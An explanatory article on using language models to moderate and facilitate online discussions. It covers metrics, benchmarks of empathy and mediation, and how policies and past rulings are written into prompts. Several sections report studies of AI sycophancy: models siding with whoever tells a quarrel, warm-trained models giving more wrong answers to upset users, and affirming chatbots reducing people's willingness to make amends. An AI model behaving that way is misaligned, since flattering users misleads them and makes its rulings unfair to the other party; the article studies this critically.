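# Language models as content moderators and discussion facilitators

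## What moderators and facilitators do, and what is handed to language models

Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule and whether to remove it, hide it, label it or leave it alone. Facilitators take part in a discussion to improve it. Online platforms and researchers are now giving parts of both jobs to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also score these models for empathy and considerate conduct, but whether a high score qualifies a model for either job depends first on what the job involves.

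### One thread, three jobs

In a hypothetical example, a town council proposes to replace a row of parking spaces with a cycle lane, and residents discuss it that day on the town's online forum, which has a rule against personal attacks. Ruth, who owns a shop on the street, writes that the lane will finish her business. Daniel replies that the shop was finished years ago and nobody will miss it. Ruth calls him an idiot. Two of Daniel's friends join in against her, and a woman who had asked a sensible question about delivery vans stops posting.

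A moderator who arrives at this point looks at the posts, hides Ruth's comment because "idiot" is a personal attack, and tells her why. Daniel's remark is arguably crueller, but it is about a shop, so a moderator who sticks to the wording of the rule may have to leave it up.

A facilitator posts a short message in the discussion without deleting anything. She notes that people seem worried about lost trade and where lorries will stop, and invites the woman who asked about vans to say when deliveries usually come.

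A mediator works with the two opponents, asking Ruth and Daniel what each needs from the street. Ruth could accept the lane if lorries could still stop before nine, and Daniel mostly wants a safe route to school. The mediator then proposes a compromise to both, which either can refuse.

The distinction between moderators and facilitators used here follows *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research from computer science and the social sciences. In that account, moderators enforce rules and keep order, usually backed by the threat of discipline. Facilitators guide the discussion, encourage people to take part and give the exchange some structure. Computer scientists mostly write "moderation" and social scientists "facilitation", but many authors use the words interchangeably. Many moderators also use a facilitator's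 methods.

Mediation, a concept from law, is defined in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) as a process in which a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement, without imposing a decision. The process usually involves building trust, hearing each side, sorting out the issues, generating options, weighing them and closing. Here it counts as a special case of facilitation, in which there are identifiable opponents. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems described by researchers as mediating merely reframe what people say to reduce friction, with no claim to a mediator's neutrality. The paper also adds a fourth role, debating, in which the system contributes its own arguments.

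Advocates of mediation fairly complain that hiding Ruth's insult does nothing to resolve the dispute over parking. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) argues that platforms which only suppress hostile posts leave room for the hostility to return. This is an untested premise of the project, but it is plausible for a quarrel like Ruth's. It has little bearing on much of what moderators remove. Reddit reports that spam, which involves no dispute to mediate, made up 54% of removals by the company's own administrators in the second half of 2025.

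### From a reminder to a ban

Human facilitators tend to work up what Korre and colleagues call an unofficial "escalation ladder". They start with acts that single nobody out, such as telling people the rules and welcoming newcomers. Next they summarise the main points and perhaps invite people who have gone quiet to contribute. If one person is causing trouble, they first talk to that person without making threats, then give a warning, then remove a post, and finally impose a temporary or permanent ban. The order of the milder steps can vary, and researchers have not agreed on a standard list of interventions, which are any acts that participants can notice or that change what they see.

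For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators about how they intervene before anyone breaks the rules. One joins a tense conversation as an ordinary participant and steers it back to the article. Another leaves a single polite comment that answers each side's concerns, and a third posts reminders to discuss the content, not the other editors. Administrators have few other options at that stage because Wikipedia's rules allow formal sanctions only after an actual offence.

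Even mild interventions can do harm. One of the nine had largely given up on early interventions because, when an administrator with no stake in the argument turns up, people assume that a sanction is coming and read a friendly reminder as a threat. A language model acting for a platform has the same problem, since the platform can ban people. Deciding when to intervene is also hard. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) gave the same discussions to expert facilitators and to language models, and found that the two differ mainly in how often they judge facilitation necessary.

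Large platforms mostly skip the milder interventions. Schluger and colleagues describe the standard response as removing an offending post after a central team finds it or receives a report about it. Some platforms limit the post's visibility instead.

### From word lists to written rules

Removal was the first part of moderation to be automated. The earliest tools compared posts with a list of banned words, or files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) liken these filters to a "find and replace" tool. A filter with "idiot" on its list would catch Ruth's post, along with any complaint about being called an idiot, but would miss Daniel's post and the spelling "1diot".

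Trained classifiers came into use for moderation around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). A policy team writes guidelines, annotators label thousands of posts by them, and engineers train a model on the labels to give new posts a category or a score. Such a model can recognise insults that nobody thought to list, and later versions take account of the surrounding words. Platforms adopted the method quickly. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent", according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a history written for the digital-rights group EFF. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaida material the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the human workforce just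 as social media use rose, and platforms relied more on automation.

A classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, which makes the rule hard to change. If the forum decides that sneering at someone's livelihood counts as a personal attack after all, annotators must label new examples and engineers must retrain the model, and going back over the old labels is often impractical. Anyone who relies on another organisation's classifier is more vulnerable, because that organisation can shut it down. Perspective API is a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

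A prompted model is a general language model that receives the rules and the post together as text and returns a ruling. The forum can add a sentence about livelihoods to the prompt, and the model will take it into account in its next ruling. At a conference that Bernard covered, Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, said that platforms can now test a policy change immediately, whereas retraining classifiers or outsourced staff takes months.

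Prompts are convenient, but Palla and colleagues at Spotify point out that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can noticeably alter a model's output. Individual misunderstandings of the policy tend to average out across a large set of labelled examples, but a prompt offers no such averaging. The people who write it learn whether the model applies the policy as they meant it only by checking its rulings against human ones.

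The newest systems use past decisions as well as written rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that take in rules and earlier decisions, as a prompted model does, but return a fixed choice or a probability, as a classifier does. Jev generally made better decisions when given similar past cases. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at distinguishing violations from acceptable posts. *Case as Judge* (2026) turns the policy itself into a library of decided cases. The system finds the cases most similar to a new post and uses their labels as votes. Moderators change the policy by editing the library, so on the forum, someone would add Daniel's remark as a violation. The test set for this method has 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which have different labels before and after a policy change.

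Because language models can write, they can help with facilitation as well as rulings. Earlier automated facilitators mostly posted standard messages or prompted people to speak according to a preset plan. *LLMediator* (2023), an early GPT-4 prototype for settling disputes online, could suggest calmer wording to Ruth before she posted, draft a message for a human mediator to edit and send, or potentially join the conversation by itself. In the first two cases, a person still decides what appears in the thread.

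### Reasons to delegate and reasons for doubt

The obvious reason to hand moderation to machines is volume. Reddit counted 2.2 billion new posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Its volunteer moderators removed over 81 million, with automated tools handling 68.6% of those removals. IT-Online reported that TikTok took down 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them through automated detection, and that 94.9% of removals in South Africa came within 24 hours of posting. These totals cover every kind of automation, including simple filters such as Reddit's AutoModerator, so they show very little about how much platforms delegate to language models.

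Language models are cheaper than people for many of these tasks, but Korre and colleagues stress that the models cost much more to run than simpler classifiers. A platform that already has a decent spam classifier gains little by replacing it with a language model.

The best reason to automate moderation may be to spare human reviewers, who decide the cases that machines do not. York and McSherry, who are generally critical of automated moderation, say its main benefit is relief for these reviewers, who look at horrific material, often for little pay and with severe effects on their mental health. Automation only shifts some of this burden to the people who label training data, because they see the same material.

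EFF quotes a 2025 joint declaration by free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies, which warns that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". According to Bernard, Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and her collaborators found that language models current in 2025 still typically mistook counterspeech, a reply that answers hateful speech, for hateful speech in at least 15–20% of cases, although asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced the errors. In *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) objects that platforms have begun using these models to remove content, detect behaviour and notify users largely without outside scrutiny.

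Better accuracy would not resolve concerns about trust and neutrality. Studies since 2022 have broadly found that people trust automated moderation less than human moderation. Facilitators are also supposed to be neutral, but Korre and colleagues cite many studies that find political and demographic bias in language models.

### Counting the mistakes

Most arguments about whether automated moderation works depend on a few ratios. A classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a decision threshold, and the system flags any post that scores above it. Suppose a batch of 10,000 comments contains 200 that break the rule.

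| Decision threshold | Rule-breaking, flagged | Rule-breaking, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 196 | 9,604 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 9,780 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. At the lower threshold, it is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags, 196 out of 9,800, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, 160 out of 356, or 45%.

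Because acceptable comments are so much more common, a system that wrongly flags only one in fifty of them is still wrong about more than half of what it flags. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 83% and cuts the false-positive rate to 0.2%, but recall falls to 50%. The model is the same in both rows. Whoever sets the threshold decides which mistakes to tolerate, and no model can make that choice correctly on technical grounds alone.

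Meta is moving more of its review to language models. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. The company also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That sounds much better, but both figures can be true because the second is a share of all content, not just of removals. Meta counts hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of even one hundred billion is a hundred million. Neither figure measures recall, so neither covers the rule-breaking posts that stayed up.

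Some error statistics do not make clear what they are a percentage of. Leaked documents, which EFF dates to 2020, showed that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This could mean that the filters deleted 77% of the nonviolent posts they examined, which is a false-positive rate, or that 77% of the posts they deleted were nonviolent, which would be terrible precision but affect far fewer people. Automated errors can also increase suddenly. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

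### A right ruling and a better discussion

These ratios measure whether rulings are correct, not whether an intervention improves the discussion. Anyone can calculate them given a rule and a set of posts whose correct labels people agree on. The moderator who hid Ruth's comment ruled correctly, but Ruth may respond by apologising, leaving the forum, or opening a new thread about censorship. To find out which of these responses hiding a comment tends to produce, researchers have to compare what people do afterwards with what they do when nobody steps in. Precision and recall do not apply to the facilitator's message about delivery vans, because it contained no ruling.

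Li and colleagues make a similar division in their tests. They score "judgment", a model's assessment of who is being unfair and where a quarrel escalates, separately from "steering", the calming message it writes. Across the twelve models they compared, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other. Both scores came from a language model, which rated only what the models wrote, not how anyone responded. When the researchers had another model play the quarrelling users, toxic wording fell after the intervention, but argumentativeness hardly changed.

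It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 people in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior who held the minority view. In one condition, the junior could privately send an objection to a language model, which reworded it and posted it as its own. Juniors took part more, but felt less safe in the group and less satisfied with the discussion.

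## What empathy and prosocial benchmarks say about a model

A prosocial benchmark scores a model for empathy, respect, de-escalation or similar conduct. It may be a sensible starting point for choosing a model to look after a forum, since calming an argument is close to what these tests are meant to measure. But "empathy" can refer to several different abilities in a test, and a model can have one and lack the rest.

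In the quarrel about the cycle lane, one ability is inferring what someone feels, for instance that Ruth called Daniel an idiot because she is frightened for her shop. Another is expressed empathy, which is language that readers take as understanding and concern, whatever produced it. An example is "It must be hard to see something you built put at risk", which a model can write to anyone who owns a shop. Fairness to both sides is separate from these two abilities. A fair model gives Daniel's wish for a safe route the same hearing as Ruth's worry about trade, and reaches the same view of the quarrel whichever of them describes it.

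A moderator mostly needs to be fair. Inferring what a writer meant also helps, because it can determine whether a remark is a joke or an insult, but expressing empathy matters only in the notice that explains the ruling. A facilitator needs all three abilities. A facilitator who seems unfair will fail, since either opponent can leave, and expressing empathy can create that impression. Ruth would probably welcome the sentence about something she built, while Daniel might conclude that the facilitator had taken her side.

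### A benchmark made of Reddit quarrels

The closest thing to a benchmark for this work is a December 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which tested models as mediators. They collected 1,834 posts from Reddit communities about games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sports and technology. Gemini 2.5 rated each post from 0 to 10 for how likely its comments were to contain a flame war, and the researchers kept posts that scored at least 7. Gemini also identified the two users who had fought most in each discussion. The researchers then extracted every branch in which both users appeared, including comments by bystanders, which gave them 737 disputes.

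Judgment (saying who is being unfair and where a quarrel escalates) and steering (writing the calming message) have no answer key, so Li and colleagues created a separate set of scoring principles for each dispute. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each proposed five to ten principles, GPT-4.1 merged the lists, and three trained annotators kept, edited, deleted or added items. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, served as the model judge (a language model that scores the output of other models) and used the principles to score each output from 1 to 10.

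The twelve models' average scores ranged from 7.81 for Llama-3.2-3B to 8.41 for both Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Commercial models scored higher than open ones as a group, and Li and colleagues conclude that they clearly outperform them, but the two groups' scores overlap. Qwen3-8B averaged 8.23, slightly above GPT-5 at 8.21, and the older GPT-4.1 scored higher than both. Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, averaged 8.03.

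Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Li and colleagues do not report how much a model's scores vary from one dispute to the next. If the standard deviation were one point, an average over 737 disputes would have a standard error of about 0.04 (one divided by the square root of 737). On that assumption, the 0.6-point gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance, and the judge's scores would probably show a similar gap on new disputes. The 0.02-point gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 could easily be chance.

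Adding more disputes would not reveal what drives the judge's scores. A judge that gives higher scores to long, orderly prose would produce a stable ranking of models by how long and orderly their prose is. The scale also lacks reference points, because Li and colleagues publish no score for a skilled human mediator or for a stock line such as "Please keep it civil". If the stock line would get 7.7, the models are barely better than it, but if it would get 3, even the weakest model did well. The topic also matters about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5's steering scores range from 7.78 on religion to 8.53 on games, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst model averages.

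Li and colleagues included human mediators only in a separate comparison of wording. They took human-written mediation messages from an earlier dataset, which they chose partly because some of it came from Reddit, and compared them with the models' messages on eleven measures. The models' messages were much longer and denser, and their readability was about two standard deviations lower, a very large difference. Human mediators asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. The models used fewer toxic words and were about equally directive. Some of these differences may come from the disputes themselves, since the human messages responded to other conversations. More importantly, nobody rated which messages were better, so the study doesn't show whether Ruth would be more likely to answer a human mediator's one question about delivery times than to read a dense, balanced analysis.

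### From a score to a job

If the forum's owner gives a model the cycle-lane thread because it scored 8.4, the owner is assuming, among other things, that the test and the job are the same task.

The benchmark overlaps only partly with a facilitator's work. Li and colleagues gave the models full-blown disputes, whereas a facilitator has to notice a dispute developing and often should stay quiet. No model had to write a follow-up. The overlap with moderation is even smaller, because the benchmark contains no forum rules to apply. Li and colleagues took the link between judgment and steering scores as a sign of a shared ability. They may be right, but the same judge marked both tasks, and a bias toward a certain style would raise both scores.

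Newer benchmarks follow longer conversations. *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from MIT Media Lab, describes a 2026 test in which a language model plays teenagers and adults in 48,540 conversations with ten models. A model judge checks for about 800 behaviours, such as recommending professional help or making value judgments on the user's behalf. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores describe conduct under controlled stress tests and do not estimate how often the conduct occurs in ordinary use or measure effects on people. ImpactBench also pairs one user with one assistant, so it does not test whether a model is fair to a user's opponent who is reading the same conversation.

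The owner is also relying on the judge, LLaMA-3-8B. It comes from the same family as two of the models tested, though it can hardly have favoured them, since they finished in the last two places. The marking schemes are a subtler concern, because they began as principles of good mediation suggested by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models were also tested. The annotators could correct those principles but did not check the scores, so the study does not measure how closely LLaMA-3-8B's scores match a person's.

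Studies comparing model judges with people have had mixed results. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and three trained annotators rate the same 70 dialogues. The correlation between the model's ratings and the annotators' average was 0.65 for empathy but only 0.34 for ethical guidance (spotting and handling ethical risks). The annotators agreed with one another about equally well on both, so human disagreement about ethics does not explain the gap. A judge like this is better at recognising caring language than sound guidance, but sound guidance matters more when choosing a moderator.

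ImpactBench's judge did better: experts agreed with 80.5% of its verdicts and disagreed with only 6.9%. However, agreement among experts on an outside panel ranged from very poor to middling, depending on the behaviour. For the behaviours with the lowest agreement, there is little human consensus for a judge to match.

Li and colleagues simulated the users with a small language model, which they call Qwen3-4B in one place and LLaMA-3-8B in another. Their table of results covers only the six open models. The users' toxicity, which they measured by counting negative words, ranged from 25.4 after messages by Qwen3-4B to 39.9 after messages by Qwen2.5-7B. Argumentativeness, which weighs disagreement against politeness, stayed between 5.99 and 6.42. The figure for excessive capital letters was 0.30 for all six models.

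The table does not give the same measures for threads without mediation, so readers can use it to compare mediators with each other but not to tell whether any of them did better than no mediation. It therefore cannot confirm the reported fall in toxic wording.

A fair baseline would also need simulated users. Li and colleagues compare each simulated continuation with the original thread, which mixes the effect of the message with the effect of replacing angry people with a language model. Language models are often calmer than people, so a simulated Ruth might calm down even without a facilitator. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2024 reply to Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change, then used a classifier to label the emotions in the posts and replies. The replies tended to be more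 neutral than the posts. One model, Gemma, gave neutral replies to more than half of the Reddit posts in every emotional category, from joy to anger.

A real user might get angrier than the one in a calm test, and the test score would then mean little unless the model behaved just as well. Deng and colleagues tested this with 298 scenarios drawn from a dataset of ethically loaded conversations. Their simulated users began with mild detachment, moved on to blame, challenged the assistant directly and finally gave up on the conversation. The researchers ran five models through every scenario, with and without this escalation. They counted a breakdown when, for example, an assistant repeated a refusal word for word or agreed that some harm did not matter. GPT-4o broke down at least once in 64% of dialogues without the escalation and 77% with it, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so in 79% and 91%.

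The exact percentages deserve caution. A language model labelled the breakdowns, and although by majority vote human reviewers accepted 92% of the labels they checked, individual reviewers often disagreed. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But ImpactBench found similar lapses in 2026 models, including one that scoring only the first reply would have missed. The model first offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when pressed for a definite answer.

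### Caring words and sound judgment

The evidence that models that sound caring also tend to judge well is poor, and has been for some time. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted chatbots of the time to display empathy towards 65 human identities. The chatbots readily produced sympathetic language but did worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience. They also showed as much empathy to personas with harmful views, such as homophobia, as to the people those views harm.

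A facilitator has to talk to everyone, so equal courtesy is not necessarily a fault. But Cuadra and colleagues also found that chatbots could be encouraging about identities tied to Nazism and xenophobia, which forums generally don't want. Those systems are long obsolete, so the finding now matters mainly as an early sign that sympathetic wording and understanding are separate abilities.

Deng and colleagues' test allows a more direct comparison because it includes both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Emotional-LLaMA-8B, a version of the same model with extra training on empathy and emotional support. Two model judges rated each reply from 1 to 10.

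| Judge | Model | Empathy | Ethical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.47 | 6.58 |
| GPT-4o | Emotional-LLaMA-8B | 6.81 | 6.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.12 | 7.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Emotional-LLaMA-8B | 6.14 | 6.68 |

GPT-4o rated the model slightly higher on empathy and slightly lower on guidance after the extra training. Gemini's ratings showed almost no gain in empathy and a larger loss in guidance. The loss is therefore better supported than the gain, though neither is certain because GPT-4o's guidance ratings tracked human ones only weakly. Deng and colleagues give an example of how guidance fails in such conversations. A user says that one vase doesn't matter because stores are rich, and the assistant agrees that it may not matter much before adding that the user should still act responsibly.

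A larger experiment measured right and wrong answers, which removes most of the doubt about judges. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked each model the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories before and after the training. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to nearly 12 when the user sounded sad.

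As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the damage. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed after warmth training, except in the smallest model, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. This result matters most to forums, which are more likely to prompt a model to be kind than to retrain it.

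None of these questions involved a dispute, so a model that wrongly agrees that the Earth is flat because the user is sad might still weigh two people's complaints fairly. But a tendency to give way to upset users would probably carry over to disputes. Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs of the same tendency when users ask for personal advice.

The muting of emotion that Xu and colleagues found is harder to assess. They suggest that neutral replies could defuse heated exchanges, and a calm facilitator usually helps. But they compared the models' replies with the original posts, not with people's replies, and people may also answer angry posts more calmly than the posts themselves. The models didn't always mute emotion either. Gemma responded with anger to 21% of the Reddit posts that expressed disgust. A facilitator can also sound neutral without being fair. One that describes both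 Ruth's fear of losing her livelihood and Daniel's sneer about it as "strong feelings on both sides" has not weighed either remark.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

Expressed empathy becomes unfair when a model takes the side of the person it is talking to. Researchers call the general habit sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test for cases in which a model protects the user's self-image when criticism would be fair. When asked for personal advice, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people. ELEPHANT counts this validation as a symptom of sycophancy, but a judge that scores replies for empathy could easily count it as a merit, so the same behavior might raise a model's position in one ranking and lower it in another.

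A later part of ELEPHANT tests fairness more directly. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and pairs each with a version told by the other party. A model that finds the narrator not in the wrong both times has sided with whoever was telling the story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four 2026 models on 1,000 such pairs, using each model through both its consumer chat page and its API, the connection that other software uses.

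DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43.0% on the chat page. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24 points higher on the chat page than through the API. Klem and Peters could not tell which product features caused these differences. A forum would normally connect through the API, so the API figures are more relevant, but the forum's own instructions to the model would change the conditions again.

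Some of these double acquittals may be defensible. Klem and Peters required a one-word verdict for or against the narrator, which left no way to say that neither party did anything wrong. They also kept step-by-step reasoning off or low where they could control it. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found less siding with the narrator in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. That is only one model, but the result suggests that a forum should test the reasoning setting it plans to use.

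The rates above probably overstate the problem in open threads, where the model reads everyone's posts and has no single narrator to side with. But moderators and mediators also get one-sided accounts, which put the model in much the same position as in the test. For example, Ruth might report Daniel's remark, appeal the removal of her own, or write to the mediator privately.

Participants may not notice when a model sides with them too readily, and may even approve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models cleared the user in 51% of cases in which Reddit readers had blamed that person. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm their actions or not to. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming version were about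 one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who had talked to the other version. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, yet people rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported the same reduced willingness to make amends in the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments and 2,405 people. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not what they later did. The results are a reason for caution about using satisfaction surveys to choose a mediator. If both parties to a dispute consult the model privately and give it five stars, it may have told each of them that they were right.

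### What a low score is good for

Benchmarks can at least help rule models out. A model that cannot write a decent message about a quarrel described in a prompt, with no time pressure and no one replying, is unlikely to manage one in a live thread. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the benchmark leaves out those pressures.

Deng and colleagues tested Cosmo-3B, a small model trained specifically for prosocial conversation. It averaged 4.3 out of 10 from one judge and 3.4 from the other, and broke down in 96% of dialogues even without staged escalation. It ran without the extra instructions that the other models received, which may have hurt its results. Even so, a forum owner could reject it on these results without a field trial, and its prosocial training would have been a poor reason to choose it. Li and colleagues' scores are much less useful for ruling out models,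 because everything from a phone-sized model to GPT-5.1 scored within 0.6 points and nobody has established what score is too low.

A record of specific bad behaviour is more useful for ruling models out than an overall score. ImpactBench scores good and bad behaviour separately. Across the ten models, good behaviour appeared in 68.7% of the tests for it, while the models avoided bad behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. Averaging the two scores would let warmth and helpfulness offset lapses that should disqualify a moderator.

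An owner can also wrongly rule out a model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks hopeless as a neutral party when tested through the API, but far less so when tested on the chat page. Klem and Peters point out that ELEPHANT and another sycophancy test rank the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the least sycophantic on one and the most on the other. The tests measure different things, since the second mainly checks whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims. A mediator's owner should care more about the mirrored quarrels, and should run them with the prompt and connection the forum will use.

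A low score for expressed empathy is a poor reason to reject a model that will only rule on posts. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were at least as accurate as the warm ones in every condition, and usually more so. A forum can use such a model to decide whether "idiot" breaks its rules, and have a person or a different model tell the user affected.

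## Ruling on a single post

To rule on a post, software combines an instruction, the forum's rule and the post into one prompt, and the model estimates the probability that the post breaks the rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this setup.

### Writing the rule

"No personal attacks" leaves a lot open, and a model may fill the gaps in ways its owner did not intend. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, give the example of a hate-speech policy with no list of protected groups. A model may then overlook attacks on people for their gender, or start protecting hobbyists. They advise policy writers to define each important term, split broad categories into narrow ones, and list what falls just outside a category before what falls inside it. The owner of the cycle-lane forum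 might write:

> A participant is anyone who has posted in the thread. A personal attack is an insult or expression of contempt aimed at a participant, including name-calling and contempt for their livelihood. Criticising an argument or quoting an insult to report it is not a personal attack.

Ruth's "idiot" breaks this rule, and so does Daniel's remark that nobody will miss her shop. A post complaining about Ruth's language does not.

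Tests on real posts support including this kind of detail. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave current models different amounts of the network's policy. With only a short definition of each category, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the exact scope of each category and its exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

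Giving a model more policy text does not always help. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to justify their rulings under Bluesky's policy, each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the other rules may not have applied to any post in the sample. But Bluesky's policy is only about 3,000 words long, and models may overlook more rules in a longer policy such as Meta's, which has more than 26,000 words.

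Examples inside a rule can also backfire. For *Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom*, Grossman, Mensah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Stanford students who had built moderation bots for the chat platform Discord in 2024, mostly with OpenAI models. One student warned that if a policy gives some examples of bullying, the model may enforce it only against those. One group wanted its bot to detect "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone for weeks before asking for money. The group told the bot to look for appeals to kindness, and it began flagging innocent chats.

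An owner can look for unclear passages in a policy before they affect any user. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each draft policy without changing its meaning, then applied both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts that received different verdicts and rewrote the passages that caused the difference, repeating the process until the two versions almost always led to the same verdict.

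A written rule must be checked after each edit, but a classifier can need thousands or tens of thousands of new labels, as Willner said in a talk transcribed by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*.

### Adding earlier decisions

Human moderators also remember how they ruled on similar posts, and a prompt can include those past rulings. Mazzoni and Failla measured how much this helps Jev and Laya, two models of an unusual type called System One Models, after psychologists' term for fast, unreflective thinking. An ordinary language model writes its answer word by word, and software must then find the verdict in the text. A System One Model instead picks an option from a list, gives the probability that a statement is true, or places the post on a scale.

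Jev comes from TypeSafe AI, which opened early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Laya is open source.

Two of the five benchmarks test whether a model can identify the broken rule. PluRule pairs Reddit comments from the same discussion, one of which broke one of that community's rules. HateModerate contains sentences sorted under 41 categories of Facebook's hate-speech policy. The other three test only whether a model can recognize an offensive or unsafe post. OLID consists of tweets, HateXplain of social media posts, and ModerationBench of the Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled, with written descriptions replacing images.

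For the first two benchmarks, the models received the written rules either alone or with the five most similar earlier decisions. The other three had no written rules, so the models received the post either alone or with five earlier decisions.

| Benchmark | Measure | Jev, without decisions | Jev, with | Laya, without | Laya, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Exact match | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
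| PluRule, full test set | Exact match | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | Exact match | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| OLID | Ranking | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain | Ranking | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.515 |
| ModerationBench | Ranking | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.658 | 0.723 |

An exact match means the model picked the right rule, or correctly found that the post broke none. The ranking score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad post above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

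Earlier decisions improved Jev's results on every benchmark, though barely on HateXplain. They worsened Laya's results on OLID and HateXplain. On HateXplain, Laya labeled 61% of posts offensive without earlier decisions and 97% with them. A forum owner therefore has to test whether earlier decisions help the model the forum will use.

On HateModerate, the decisions seem to have mattered more to Jev than the written rules. It scored 52.5% with five decisions and no policy text, even when Mazzoni and Failla replaced the category names with meaningless codes. A small forum's past rulings may be less useful, because a new post will often have no close match among them.

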